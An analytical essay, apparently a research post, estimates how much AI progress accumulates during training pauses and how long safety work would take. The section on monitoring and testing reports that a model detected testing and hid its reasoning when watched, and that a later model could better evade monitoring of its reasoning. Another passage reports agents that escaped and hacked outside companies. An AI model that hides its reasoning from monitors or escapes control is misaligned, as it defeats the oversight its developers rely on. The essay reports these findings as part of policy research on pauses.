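OpenAI's history may be the closest thing to a test. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the METR analysis of the loss curve, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years but kept doing ordinary research, then applied all of that research at once, along with the extra chips that had arrived. The jump begins around March 2026, with a model that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition. gw offers this only as the best explanation so far, but OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a similar account, crediting the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment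 in computing power. If gw is right, pretraining ideas can accumulate for a long time without successful large runs. Conditions were easier than in a real pause, because OpenAI kept training reasoning models throughout and released one larger pretrained model, GPT-4.5.

A value of 0.8 for c seems fair for algorithms when only large runs stop, with 0.6 and 1 as the plausible limits.

Data doesn't need a separate weight. Longterm Wiki puts the stock of high-quality text at 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which developers may exhaust between 2026 and 2032. A pause doesn't add much to that stock or use it up. Developers can keep preparing other kinds of data, such as tasks for reinforcement learning, but Forethought's definition of software already includes those, and it's simplest to count them with algorithms here too.

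### The stored share for three kinds of pause

The table uses assumed annual growth rates of fivefold for training computation, which includes a threefold rise in installed chips, and 2.8-fold for algorithmic efficiency. Together, these make effective compute grow about 14-fold a year. The weights follow from these growth rates. The other entries are values of c, and the values for algorithms are judgments.

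| Input | Weight | Large runs stop | Large runs and new chips stop | Large runs, new chips and algorithm research stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | 0.41 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Longer runs on a bigger share of the chips | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithms and data | 0.39 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Stored share (f)** | | **0.73** | **0.24** | **0.04** |
| Longest pause for a speed multiple of 1.5 (months, R = 6) | | 4.1 | 12.7 | 76 |

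Algorithms get a lower value when no new chips are added, because researchers then have to share a fixed supply for their experiments. The 0.1 in the last column allows for universities, hobbyists and people who keep thinking about the problem regardless of the rules.

A six-month halt to large runs alone would store about 4.4 months of normal progress. Adding a freeze on new chips would reduce that to 1.4 months, and also stopping algorithm research would reduce it to about a week.

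The speed of algorithmic progress is disputed, but it has little effect on f in a halt to large runs. If efficiency doubles every 14 months instead of every eight, f is 0.71. If it doubles every five months, f is 0.74, and at Forethought's three months it is 0.76. The differences are small because chips and algorithms both keep most of their growth in this kind of pause, so their relative weights matter little. The speed matters more if new chips stop too, because algorithms are then the only remaining source of growth. In that case, f rises from 0.16 with a 14-month doubling time to 0.31 with five months and 0.38 with Forethought's three.

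For a halt to large runs, other uncertainties are bigger. Raising c for algorithms from 0.6 to 1 raises f from 0.65 to 0.81. f would be 0.84 for a company whose chip supply grows as fast as OpenAI's did, and 0.92 if a developer could make up all the lost growth in the length and share of its runs as soon as it resumed. A range of 0.65 to 0.9 seems about right for a pause of a few months. For a five-year moratorium with flat chip deliveries, the same method gives about 0.46.

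All of this assumes that the halt holds progress back, which depends on how large a training run must be before the halt covers it. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, some of them far fewer. A rule that stopped only runs above that size would have let most of these models through. Progress would have continued openly, so the halt would have delayed and stored much less of it.

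### Whether AI agents raise the stored share

AI agents now do a lot of the work in AI research, but this doesn't necessarily raise f, the fraction of normal progress that builds up during a pause, because normal progress also includes the agents' help. If agents double the speed of research both with and without a pause, f stays the same. It would rise if agents used the chips freed by a pause to do extra research, and fall if research depended on ever better agents.

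There are enough agents to fill the spare chips. OpenAI's September report counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organization in mid-August. By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), which covers a second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%, among tasks that take a person two to four hours. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over.

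The effect on progress looks much smaller. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI. Epoch's figure for the industry's best models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. However, agents became heavily used only in the summer, so their effect would barely show in an average over more than a year.

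The same article describes a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff. The median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing power for three months to keep the best coding agents. If a tenfold cut in computing power slows research by 40%, as the AI 2027 survey suggests, a 30% cut should slow it by about 8%. This implies that agents speed up research by less than 10%. The figure is very rough because it combines answers from two groups to quite different questions, but it is far below the most striking claims.

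METR cites Anthropic's staff, who estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic's report that the model raised the amount of code they merged eightfold. METR advises caution about both figures, since people may misjudge their own productivity and more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In its own test, METR gave agents the NanoGPT speedrun and compared their results with what people would have achieved for the same money. A person needs roughly 16 hours, or $2,400 of labor, for each 1% improvement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speedrun, but beyond a budget of about $3,000 at most, human labor produced more improvement for the same money. Two older models' gains disappeared when METR checked them again. Agents might do better when working with people, and the stronger models released since the test might also do better.

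Anthropic's models have also improved unusually fast. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) reproduces a METR chart that shows a gain of 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the ECI, about twice Epoch's rate for the industry. Many people attribute this to agents, but nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts it because OpenAI's models sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic may have begun large-scale training of reasoning models later. If so, agents would have little effect on f, and the evidence so far doesn't rule out this explanation.

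Whatever the cause, AI now progresses more in a normal month than it used to. Epoch AI cites a 40% acceleration in METR's task-length trend in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time from seven months to about five. The website Globaia gives a doubling time of four months. The 4.4 months of progress stored in a six-month pause would multiply task length by about 1.5 at the old rate and by 2.1 at the fastest. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such trends exaggerate what agents can do in practice. The real tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate lengthened far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

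Agents would have to become much more useful to cancel out a pause. With the weights in the table, f reaches 1 when algorithm research runs at about 1.5 times its normal speed during a halt to large runs. Beyond that point, developers would end the pause further ahead than if it had never happened. Current evidence doesn't suggest that freeing up some chips would speed up research that much. OpenAI, however, thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

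Forethought's paper gives an idea of what that might look like. It models a company that has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its computing power stays fixed. Software progress, relative to the level of software S, then follows:

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here R is research effort, which combines the AIs' labor with computing power for experiments, and a is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β for ideas getting harder to find. Better software means more and better AI labor, so R rises with S. Progress accelerates if this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of the research, which Forethought thinks is about 60% likely. It also gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of overall progress would happen in under one year, and about a 20% chance that more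 than ten would. Forethought acknowledges that these results rest heavily on guesswork.

A pause in training would cut most of this feedback. Researchers could still find better algorithms, but without training new models they couldn't turn them into better AI researchers. More efficient ways of running the existing models would let some more copies run. If R stayed fixed, each doubling of S would take longer than the one before. But the initial boost from automation would remain, and Forethought's median estimate is that software would improve eight times as fast as in 2020–2024. Even with no new chips and a weight of 0.39 for algorithms, each month of such a pause could store about three months of progress at the old pace. A pause that begins after developers have automated their research would therefore have to restrict both which models they train and what their AI researchers work on.

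## Judging how quickly stored progress is released

If developers released the 4.4 months of progress stored in a six-month halt to large training runs within four months of restarting, capabilities would advance at 2.1 times their normal speed. If they took two years, capabilities would advance at just under 1.2 times normal speed. Doubling the release period, R, reduces the surge as much as halving f.

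### Catching up or resuming

In an AI Impacts post, Zach Stein-Perlman contrasts full catch-up after a pause (f = 1) with progress that resumes at its old rate (f = 0). If a leading company pauses alone, it gets its lead back in the first case, but in the second it loses a month of lead for every month it waits.

He suggests a thought experiment for choosing between them. Suppose someone had trained a model in 2018 with as much computation as OpenAI later used for GPT-4. If that model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, progress comes mostly from computation, and developers can catch up as soon as they have enough chips. If it would have been much worse, developers also need knowledge that takes time to build up.

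He expects something in between partly because developers learn by doing. He argues that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better. Some algorithmic improvements also work, or become worthwhile, only at larger scales. Most of the feedback loops mentioned earlier, such as revenue and AI tools, also make catching up harder. One may have the opposite effect, since frightening capabilities could turn governments or the public against AI.

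The lessons developers miss by skipping training runs probably matter little after a short pause. If the stock of chips triples each year, it grows ninefold in two years, so the first big run after a two-year pause would be roughly the tenfold step in Stein-Perlman's example. After five years, the stock would be 243 times as large, and developers would be more than two such steps behind without having learned from the runs in between.

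The resume model is hard to believe if the halt covers only large runs, because researchers can find many improvements without them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs past innovations and calculates what fraction of them researchers could still have developed under various limits on computation. It concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

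### What happened to other technologies

Stein-Perlman doubted that history offered a good comparison, which would have to be a technology with an input that kept growing while something outside the field held the technology back. Jeffrey Heninger looked for one in the AI Impacts study of overhang in other technologies and found no good examples. He searched several hundred graphs, drawn from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, most of them on costs and production. He looked for a steady trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. To count as overhang, the pause needed an outside cause, such as war or regulation, and better inputs had to drive the growth that followed. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

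The closest case was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Over the next two years the record rose very quickly, almost to its old trend, and then stalled again. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but it also brought jet engines, which became widely available to private buyers after 1958. Drivers took about five years to put them in cars, and most of the catching up then took two years. Heninger points out that even the most expensive of these cars cost only tens of millions of dollars, and that a more important technology might have got its equivalent of the jet engine sooner. AI developers would have more money and more reason to hurry.

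Optical cables fit the pattern better, but their pause had a technical cause. The fourth generation of cables required three design changes at once, so it came late and brought a bigger improvement. Heninger rightly excludes this case, though it may still be a useful guide to a restart in which developers have to make new chips, new model designs and new data work together.

A reader suggested navies as a possible example of overhang, because a treaty limited the building of battleships until 1936. Heninger found total tonnage figures that seemed to show overhang in the US Navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in the other great powers' navies. He then learned that the figures mixed warships with support ships and were sometimes wrong by about a factor of ten. The size of a navy also depends mostly on the international situation, so he left his conclusion unchanged.

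Heninger thinks overhang is rare partly because governments seldom lift restrictions completely. In 1974, for example, scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). A conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt. He also expects a banned technology to lose investors, talent and demand. These reasons apply much more to a long moratorium than to a company pausing for a few weeks.

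The study is weaker evidence than its "No" suggests, because so few of the technologies had a pause with an outside cause. Of the pauses with outside causes that Heninger describes, only the one in land speed records both ended and left usable data, and it was followed by partial catch-up. The study shows that the full pattern is rare across technologies, but it doesn't show what usually happens after a pause with an outside cause.

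Another objection, from a commenter on the AI Impacts blog, is that the bottleneck in AI may be computation, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. In many other technologies, the bottleneck is research into the technology itself, so better inputs don't build up into an overhang. The objection seems right for a halt to large training runs, because customers would keep buying computing power, much as the military kept buying jet engines. It is less convincing for a ban on AI as a whole, which would remove many of the chips' buyers.

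### Developers that had to catch up

Meta's recent history offers a more direct estimate. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta announced a new lab in June 2025 to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The lab spent nine months rebuilding Meta's systems and released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta says the work covered model architecture, optimization and the selection of training data. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's claim that its new methods can match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computation.

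Muse Spark came close to the frontier but didn't reach it. daily.dev reports that it ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 42.5 against about 76 for its rivals. So even a company with plenty of money needed more than ten months to catch up fully.

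A developer returning from a pause might be faster than Meta, because it would still have its staff and working software. But Meta could learn from rivals that were ahead of it, and after a worldwide moratorium nobody would be ahead. Gan's model gives an idea of how much learning from a leader could matter. In its main scenario, a country six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's knowledge. Gan derives this share from assumptions about how fast the follower catches up, not from measurements.

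OpenAI may have had something closer to a release of stored progress. If gw is right about the company's accumulated pretraining research, the release began around March 2026, had lasted about eight months when OpenAI published its loss figures in November, and may still be going on.

There is little evidence on developers that were short of chips and then got more. Anthropic describes a scenario for 2028 in which Chinese companies exploit loopholes in restrictions on their access to computing power and quickly catch up with the frontier, but this is a competitor's forecast of something nobody has yet observed. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. With the leader's computing power, it takes only 4.4 months, even without learning anything from the leader.

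Building a cluster can take longer than all the later steps together. Epoch AI gives the example of xAI, which had to build Colossus, a cluster of over 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, before it could train Grok 3. Construction took 122 days, which Epoch AI calls astonishing; lead times of one to two years are more typical. A developer whose new data centers are finished during a pause skips this step when the pause ends.

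### Catching up in models of AI progress

Gan's figure of 4.4 months also applies to a leader that restarts after a six-month pause. In both cases, a developer makes six months of normal progress using the chips available six months later, at an average of about 1.35 times normal speed.

Gan's other paper gives a general formula for this kind of catching up. Suppose developers would reach some capability t₀ months into the scenario without a pause, and a pause of T months at the start delays it to month t. If research capacity doubles every 12 months, then:

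2^(t/12) = 2^(t₀/12) + 2^(T/12) − 1

The delay, t − t₀, shrinks slowly as progress continues. Developers need about nine months to recover half the time lost to a one-year pause, and almost 11 months to recover half the time lost to a six-month pause. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computation for research only doubles its speed, which limits how much more chips help.

The model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which computation drives algorithmic progress, implies a similar pace. After a change in the growth of computation, algorithmic progress settles at a new rate with a half-life "on the order of months". For small changes, their equations give:

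half-life = ln(2) / (λg)

Here g is the growth rate of computation for experiments, and λ measures how strongly research speed responds to that computation. If the computation triples each year, the half-life is 7.6 months with λ = 1 and about 15 months with λ = 0.5. Gan's assumptions, λ = 0.5 and a fourfold yearly increase, give exactly 12 months.

Whitfill and colleagues' model also shows when each of Stein-Perlman's two possibilities would occur. In the model, long-run capabilities depend on how much computation developers have, regardless of when they got it. After a pause, capabilities eventually return to their old path if computation does, but they stay behind if computation only resumes its old growth rate from a lower level. The paper's own forecast is for a lasting slowdown, based on OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which growth slows from about 2028. They estimate that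 AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

Neither model includes the time it takes to train an AI system, though Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that there must be some delay between getting chips and having a finished system. The omission matters most for Gan's longest pauses. After a five-year pause, catch-up in Gan's model takes just under a month, which is probably too short for even one large pretraining run.

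### The steps of a restart

OpenAI's restart in August 2026 was gradual. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after two weeks without reinforcement learning on its latest models, the company began with smaller-scale training and evaluations. It kept its largest planned run on hold until this work had produced more evidence about the models' behavior and the safeguards. Many other workloads had to wait for engineers to move them to more secure systems.

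The table gives estimates of how long each step would take a developer that already has its chips. These are judgments, because developers rarely publish how long these steps take.

| Step | Duration (months) | Possible during the pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chips and workloads back to training | 0.5–1 | Partly |
| Trial runs with new methods | 1–3 | Yes, if small runs remain legal |
| Pretraining | 2–4 | No |
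| Post-training, including reinforcement learning | 1–3 | No |
| Testing before wide use | 0.5–1 | No |
| **Total** | **5–12** | |

Meta's experience roughly supports these figures. Its nine-month rebuild falls within the total. Fortune (2026) reports that Muse Spark 1.1 came out three months after the first version, which suggests that a company with a working model can improve it within a quarter.

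For a pause of up to about two years, a reasonable range for R is five to 12 months, with a central value of nine. The first new model may not use everything developers stored, as Muse Spark's fourth place suggests, so R could be longer. R could be as short as 3.5 months if developers finish their trial runs during the pause and have their chips ready, and AI agents might shorten the preparation and post-training further. The range assumes the pause ends all at once. Rules that lift it in steps would lengthen R.

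If a pause stops only reinforcement learning, developers can restart from a model they have already pretrained, which shortens the total to between three and eight months.

The next table shows the speed multiple for a halt to large runs, with f = 0.73.

| Pause (months) | R = 5 | R = 9 | R = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

These are averages, and real progress would be less even. After a six-month pause, developers could improve existing models within weeks, but the first newly pretrained model might take nine months. It would bring up to 13.4 months of normal progress at once, compared with nine months of progress in a normal nine-month cycle. Safety researchers would have more time to prepare than the averages imply, but they would be preparing for a model that nobody had been able to test.

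R probably grows with the length of a pause. If the stock of chips kept tripling each year during a five-year halt, developers would have 243 times as many chips at the end. They would need three training runs to reach the scale those chips allow if each run could be at most ten times larger than the last. At five to 12 months per run, that would take 15 to 36 months, but one to two years seems more realistic because developers with that many chips could finish the smaller runs quickly. With about 44 months of stored progress, the speed multiple would be between 2.8 and 4.7, compared with 5.9 if R stayed at nine months.

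A moratorium that discouraged investors would store less progress, but developers might release it faster. If chip deliveries stayed flat for five years, the stock of chips would grow only 6.5-fold, an increase that a single training run could use. With f = 0.46 and R = 9, the speed multiple would be 4.1, about the same as with faster growth in chips and a longer release.

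## Estimating how long the safety work takes

The shortest sufficient pause depends on the protection deficit, D, and the safety rate, k, and nobody has measured either. Published estimates are usually of how long some piece of safety work would take. If safety work keeps pace with normal progress (k = 1), the deficit equals that time in months.

The work falls into four parts: securing model weights, improving alignment (getting models to do what people intend), building monitoring and tests, and preparing outside institutions. Different teams can work on these at the same time, so the total time depends more on the slowest part than on the sum of all four. The parts still depend on each other somewhat, because a developer can't confirm that alignment has improved without tests it trusts.

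### What each part requires

Weight security would be finished when neither a well-funded thief nor the model itself could copy the weights out of the developer's systems. In *We’re Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thought that good enough information security "could take years to build up". He supported RSPs and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He worried that people who stole a model could later make it more dangerous without an expensive new training run. That is a reason to want good security early, but it doesn't explain why building it would take years, and he didn't break the estimate down.

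OpenAI's two-week halt in August 2026 was long enough to tighten controls for small-scale training, but the company was not trying to meet the standard Karnofsky had in mind.

Developers also need stronger security as attackers improve. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that two OpenAI models broke through a simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, took just over five hours. The network had no human defenders, so a real company should be harder to break into. Still, a developer that secures its weights against today's models may have to improve its security again soon after a restart.

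In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a demanding goal for alignment: when a developer's alignment process appears to have worked, the developer should have good reason to believe that it has. They thought solving the problem definitively "could easily take many years". Karnofsky did not estimate how long it would take, because the field was so young and still needed breakthroughs. He thought even decades of hard work might not be enough.

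Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is more hopeful. He believes that "even an extra year or two" of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This doesn't directly contradict Karnofsky, who was asking when the world would be ready, because a developer could greatly reduce the risk and still be far from ready.

Some researchers think the deficit is already small. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, from March 2026, describes two of them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he expects current methods to be enough. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. Garriga-Alonso argues that models learn to understand human values from their training text,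 and that developers can safely fail many times because progress is so smooth. A surge would end that smoothness, so people who think the deficit is small for this reason should worry more about overhang. Both men formed their views before the summer of 2026, when The Indian Express and others reported that agents under test at OpenAI had escaped and hacked outside companies.

All of these estimates are arguments. Nobody has derived them from how long earlier alignment problems took to solve.

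Work on monitoring and testing would be finished when a developer could tell a safe model from one that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. Developers seem to be moving away from that goal. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI's report on its next model, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes more signs that the model recognizes tests and, in some tests, a greater ability to evade monitoring of its reasoning. Pachocki hopes to make such monitoring more reliable but expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress in general.

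Building tests is the only part of the work with a measured duration. The UK institute spent five months designing, building and securing its simulated network, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it. This is a single test of hacking ability, and tests of honesty are probably harder to build. But it suggests that test builders need a lead of about half a year, and that a test designed for current models can be outdated by the time it is ready.

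Outside institutions would be ready when someone other than the developer could check its claims and stop it if they were false. Amodei proposes starting with embedded evaluators from organizations such as METR, who would have the same access as employees and would inspect training as well as finished models. Companies can promise this access quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did so on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Another Amodei essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also have the law require regular risk reports and independent evaluation. The later steps of Amodei's plan look much slower, since they include industry-wide limits, which may need antitrust exemptions, and an agreement with China that both sides can verify. There is little evidence on how long these steps would take, though *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow.

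This slowness is one reason to begin before a crisis. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) argues that AI development should probably slow down now, until there is enough security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters most. Christiano is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped invent the method of training models on human feedback.

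### Whether safety research advances during a pause

In 2023, Nora Belrose made the main case against expecting much from a pause. Alignment researchers learn by watching how a model behaves, correcting it and watching again. During a pause they could do this only with existing models, which at the time meant GPT-4 or weaker, and she thought they could already align those pretty well. She cited the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study. They wrote theory and ran toy experiments, and in her view the results were of little use or even misleading. She called this period a "winter" and expected a pause to bring another.

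Pachocki's account of OpenAI's research partly supports her view. He describes past gains in alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined with general AI progress". Training on human feedback was key to the early AI assistants, and developers could monitor models' reasoning only once they had models that reasoned in words. Even so, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share a safety standard.

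The disagreement is about the value of k during the pause. Suppose safety work runs at rate k while large training runs are halted, and keeps pace with normal progress afterwards. The formula for the shortest sufficient pause then simplifies to:

T = D / (k − f)

With f = 0.73, the central estimate for a halt to large runs, pausing reduces the deficit only if k is above 0.73. Belrose therefore only has to show that a pause would slow safety research by more than about a quarter, not that it would stop it.

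Her historical example doesn't show that, because researchers in a pause today would keep the models they already have. Amodei agrees with her about 2023. He thinks studying alignment then was like trying to "study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria", but he now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. Karnofsky thought researchers could learn a huge amount even from the models of 2023. Researchers still have plenty to learn, since Amodei acknowledges that they understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*).

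But Belrose's argument gets stronger as a pause goes on. Researchers would probably make the easiest discoveries first, and what they learned from old models would become less relevant to the next ones. If k started at 1.5 and halved every year, it would fall below 0.73 after about 12.5 months. By then the pause would have closed 4.2 months of the deficit. Each further month would store more progress than safety researchers could make safe, which would start to undo the gain. This rate of decline is invented, but any steady decline in k toward zero limits how much one pause can achieve.

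A developer could get around this limit by pausing again with a newer model to study. Karnofsky imagined something similar, in which developers scale up a little, stop, and repeat, for decades if necessary.

A pause also delays a dangerous level of capability by more if it starts closer to that level. A 12-month halt with f = 0.73 and a release period of nine months delays the dangerous level by about 11.5 months if that level is one month of normal progress away when the halt begins. If it is 18 months away, the delay is just over three months, because developers have used up all the stored progress by the time they reach it. With such an early start, a halt to large runs would have to last about 24 months to gain Amodei's extra year, and developers would then reach the dangerous level during the surge, about six months after the restart.

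Pausing late also gives researchers more relevant models to study, so k should be higher. But a developer that waits too long may pass the dangerous level before it notices.

### What AI agents can do for safety research

AI agents can already do some alignment research very well. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports an August 2026 experiment on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their results. The scoring system rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

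In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' top method for each of the ten failures improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods they selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

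The comparison favors the agents because, unlike the people, they could test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

A second experiment is closer to what a developer would need in a pause, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65%, while the released model, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. If this carried over to new models, developers could do in days some alignment work that now takes much longer.

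But Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is what a developer would do next. Their method also requires a test score to optimize, and some dangerous failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each attempt to fix them would take far longer than half an hour. For this reason, Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities.

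AI models are much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better research proposal from each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing. The margin of error is about ten points, and most models did no better than chance. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the model did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time.

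Fortune (2026) reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the work OpenAI's researchers give to agents, and that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

These results suggest a limit on how much agents can raise k. Suppose half of safety work has a clear score, and agents make that half ten times faster. Safety work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Even if agents finished the measurable half instantly, the total speed would only double. If just a fifth of the work has a clear score, making that fifth ten times faster would make the whole about 1.2 times as fast.

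Agents also speed up capability research, so k rises only if they speed up safety research more. If they made safety research 1.8 times as fast and capability research 1.2 times as fast, k would rise from 1 to 1.5.

A pause could raise k by freeing people and chips for safety work. People may be the scarcer of the two. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, whose agents outperformed human researchers on another well-defined alignment problem, write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Moving capability researchers to safety would ease that shortage. Extra chips would matter more for studying the slow, multi-day failures that Chen and colleagues describe. As *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues, the time available still matters even if AIs do all the alignment work.

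Without a pause, k has probably been about 1 or somewhat lower in 2026. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than the model before it, which suggests progress. But GPT-6.2 Astra performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes this as a loss of ground, because the tests become less reliable as models improve. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that its own models behave in misaligned ways from "very low" to "low".

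If k is still below 1 after the restart, safety work will fall behind again, however much the pause achieved. At k = 0.9, it will fall behind by another 1.2 months every year.

### Low, middle and high cases

The three values of D below are judgments based on this evidence:

- **One month.** The developer has nearly finished its protections and mainly needs to tighten its controls. OpenAI's two weeks and the six weeks that Anthropic announced are on this scale.
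- **Six months.** The developer lacks tests and monitoring it can trust, and needs slightly longer than the UK institute spent on one hard test.
- **Eighteen months.** Alignment itself is behind, by the middle of Amodei's range of one to two years.

During the pause, a k of 0.8 represents Belrose's concern that researchers would soon run short of things to learn, and a k of 1 means that safety research keeps pace. A k of 1.5 would require agents to help safety much more than capabilities, or the developer to move many of its researchers to safety work. The table gives the shortest sufficient pause, in months, for a halt to large runs with f = 0.73 and a safety rate of 1 after the restart.

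| Deficit (D) | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 86 | 22 | 7.8 |
| 18 months | 257 | 67 | 23 |

The middle case requires a pause of almost two years to make up a six-month deficit, because most of the safety work done during the pause goes toward covering stored progress. With these values of f and a nine-month release period, any pause longer than about six months raises the speed multiple above 1.5. Only the two shortest pauses in the table stay within that limit.

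The column for k = 0.8 is the least reliable, because k is so close to f. If f were 0.65, the bottom of its likely range, a six-month deficit would require a pause of 40 months instead of 86. If f were 0.8 or higher, no pause would be long enough.

Karnofsky's longer estimates fall outside the table. If alignment needs 20 years of work at k = 1, a halt to large runs would have to last about 74 years. In 2023 he wanted a much broader pause, which would also have stopped production of the most useful chips and the search for better algorithms. He warned that if a ban covered only large training runs, lifting it might lead to "extraordinarily fast progress", so at least one prominent supporter of RSPs took overhang seriously. He still guessed, with very low confidence, that an American ban of this kind would be good if the public broadly supported it, because it would show other countries how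 serious the danger was and might lead to stricter limits.

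## Checking a pause by one company: the cases of 2026

The training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 last weeks, at the short end of every estimate so far. Each covers only part of one company's work, and rivals carry on meanwhile. To tell how much overhang such a pause creates, and how much safety work it allows, an outsider needs answers to five questions:

1. What stopped? Holding back a finished model doesn't count as a pause in scaling.
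2. What continued? The more research goes on, the higher the stored share, f.
3. Who can verify the dates? If a training run wasn't going to start any earlier, postponing it on paper delays nothing.
4. What ends the pause? A company can relax its own sense of being ready more easily than a test it published beforehand.
5. What did rivals do meanwhile? Their progress limits how long the company can afford to wait.

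### Holding back Mythos, February to June

In October 2026 Amodei answered a critic by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was holding back Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities, for four months. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had these models in February and released them generally in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them.

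This was a hold on release, not a pause in scaling. It ended when the missing protection was ready, as a responsible-scaling pause should. But Amodei presented it as a costly choice rather than a requirement of Anthropic's RSP. The company had also dropped its original promise to pause the same month the hold began.

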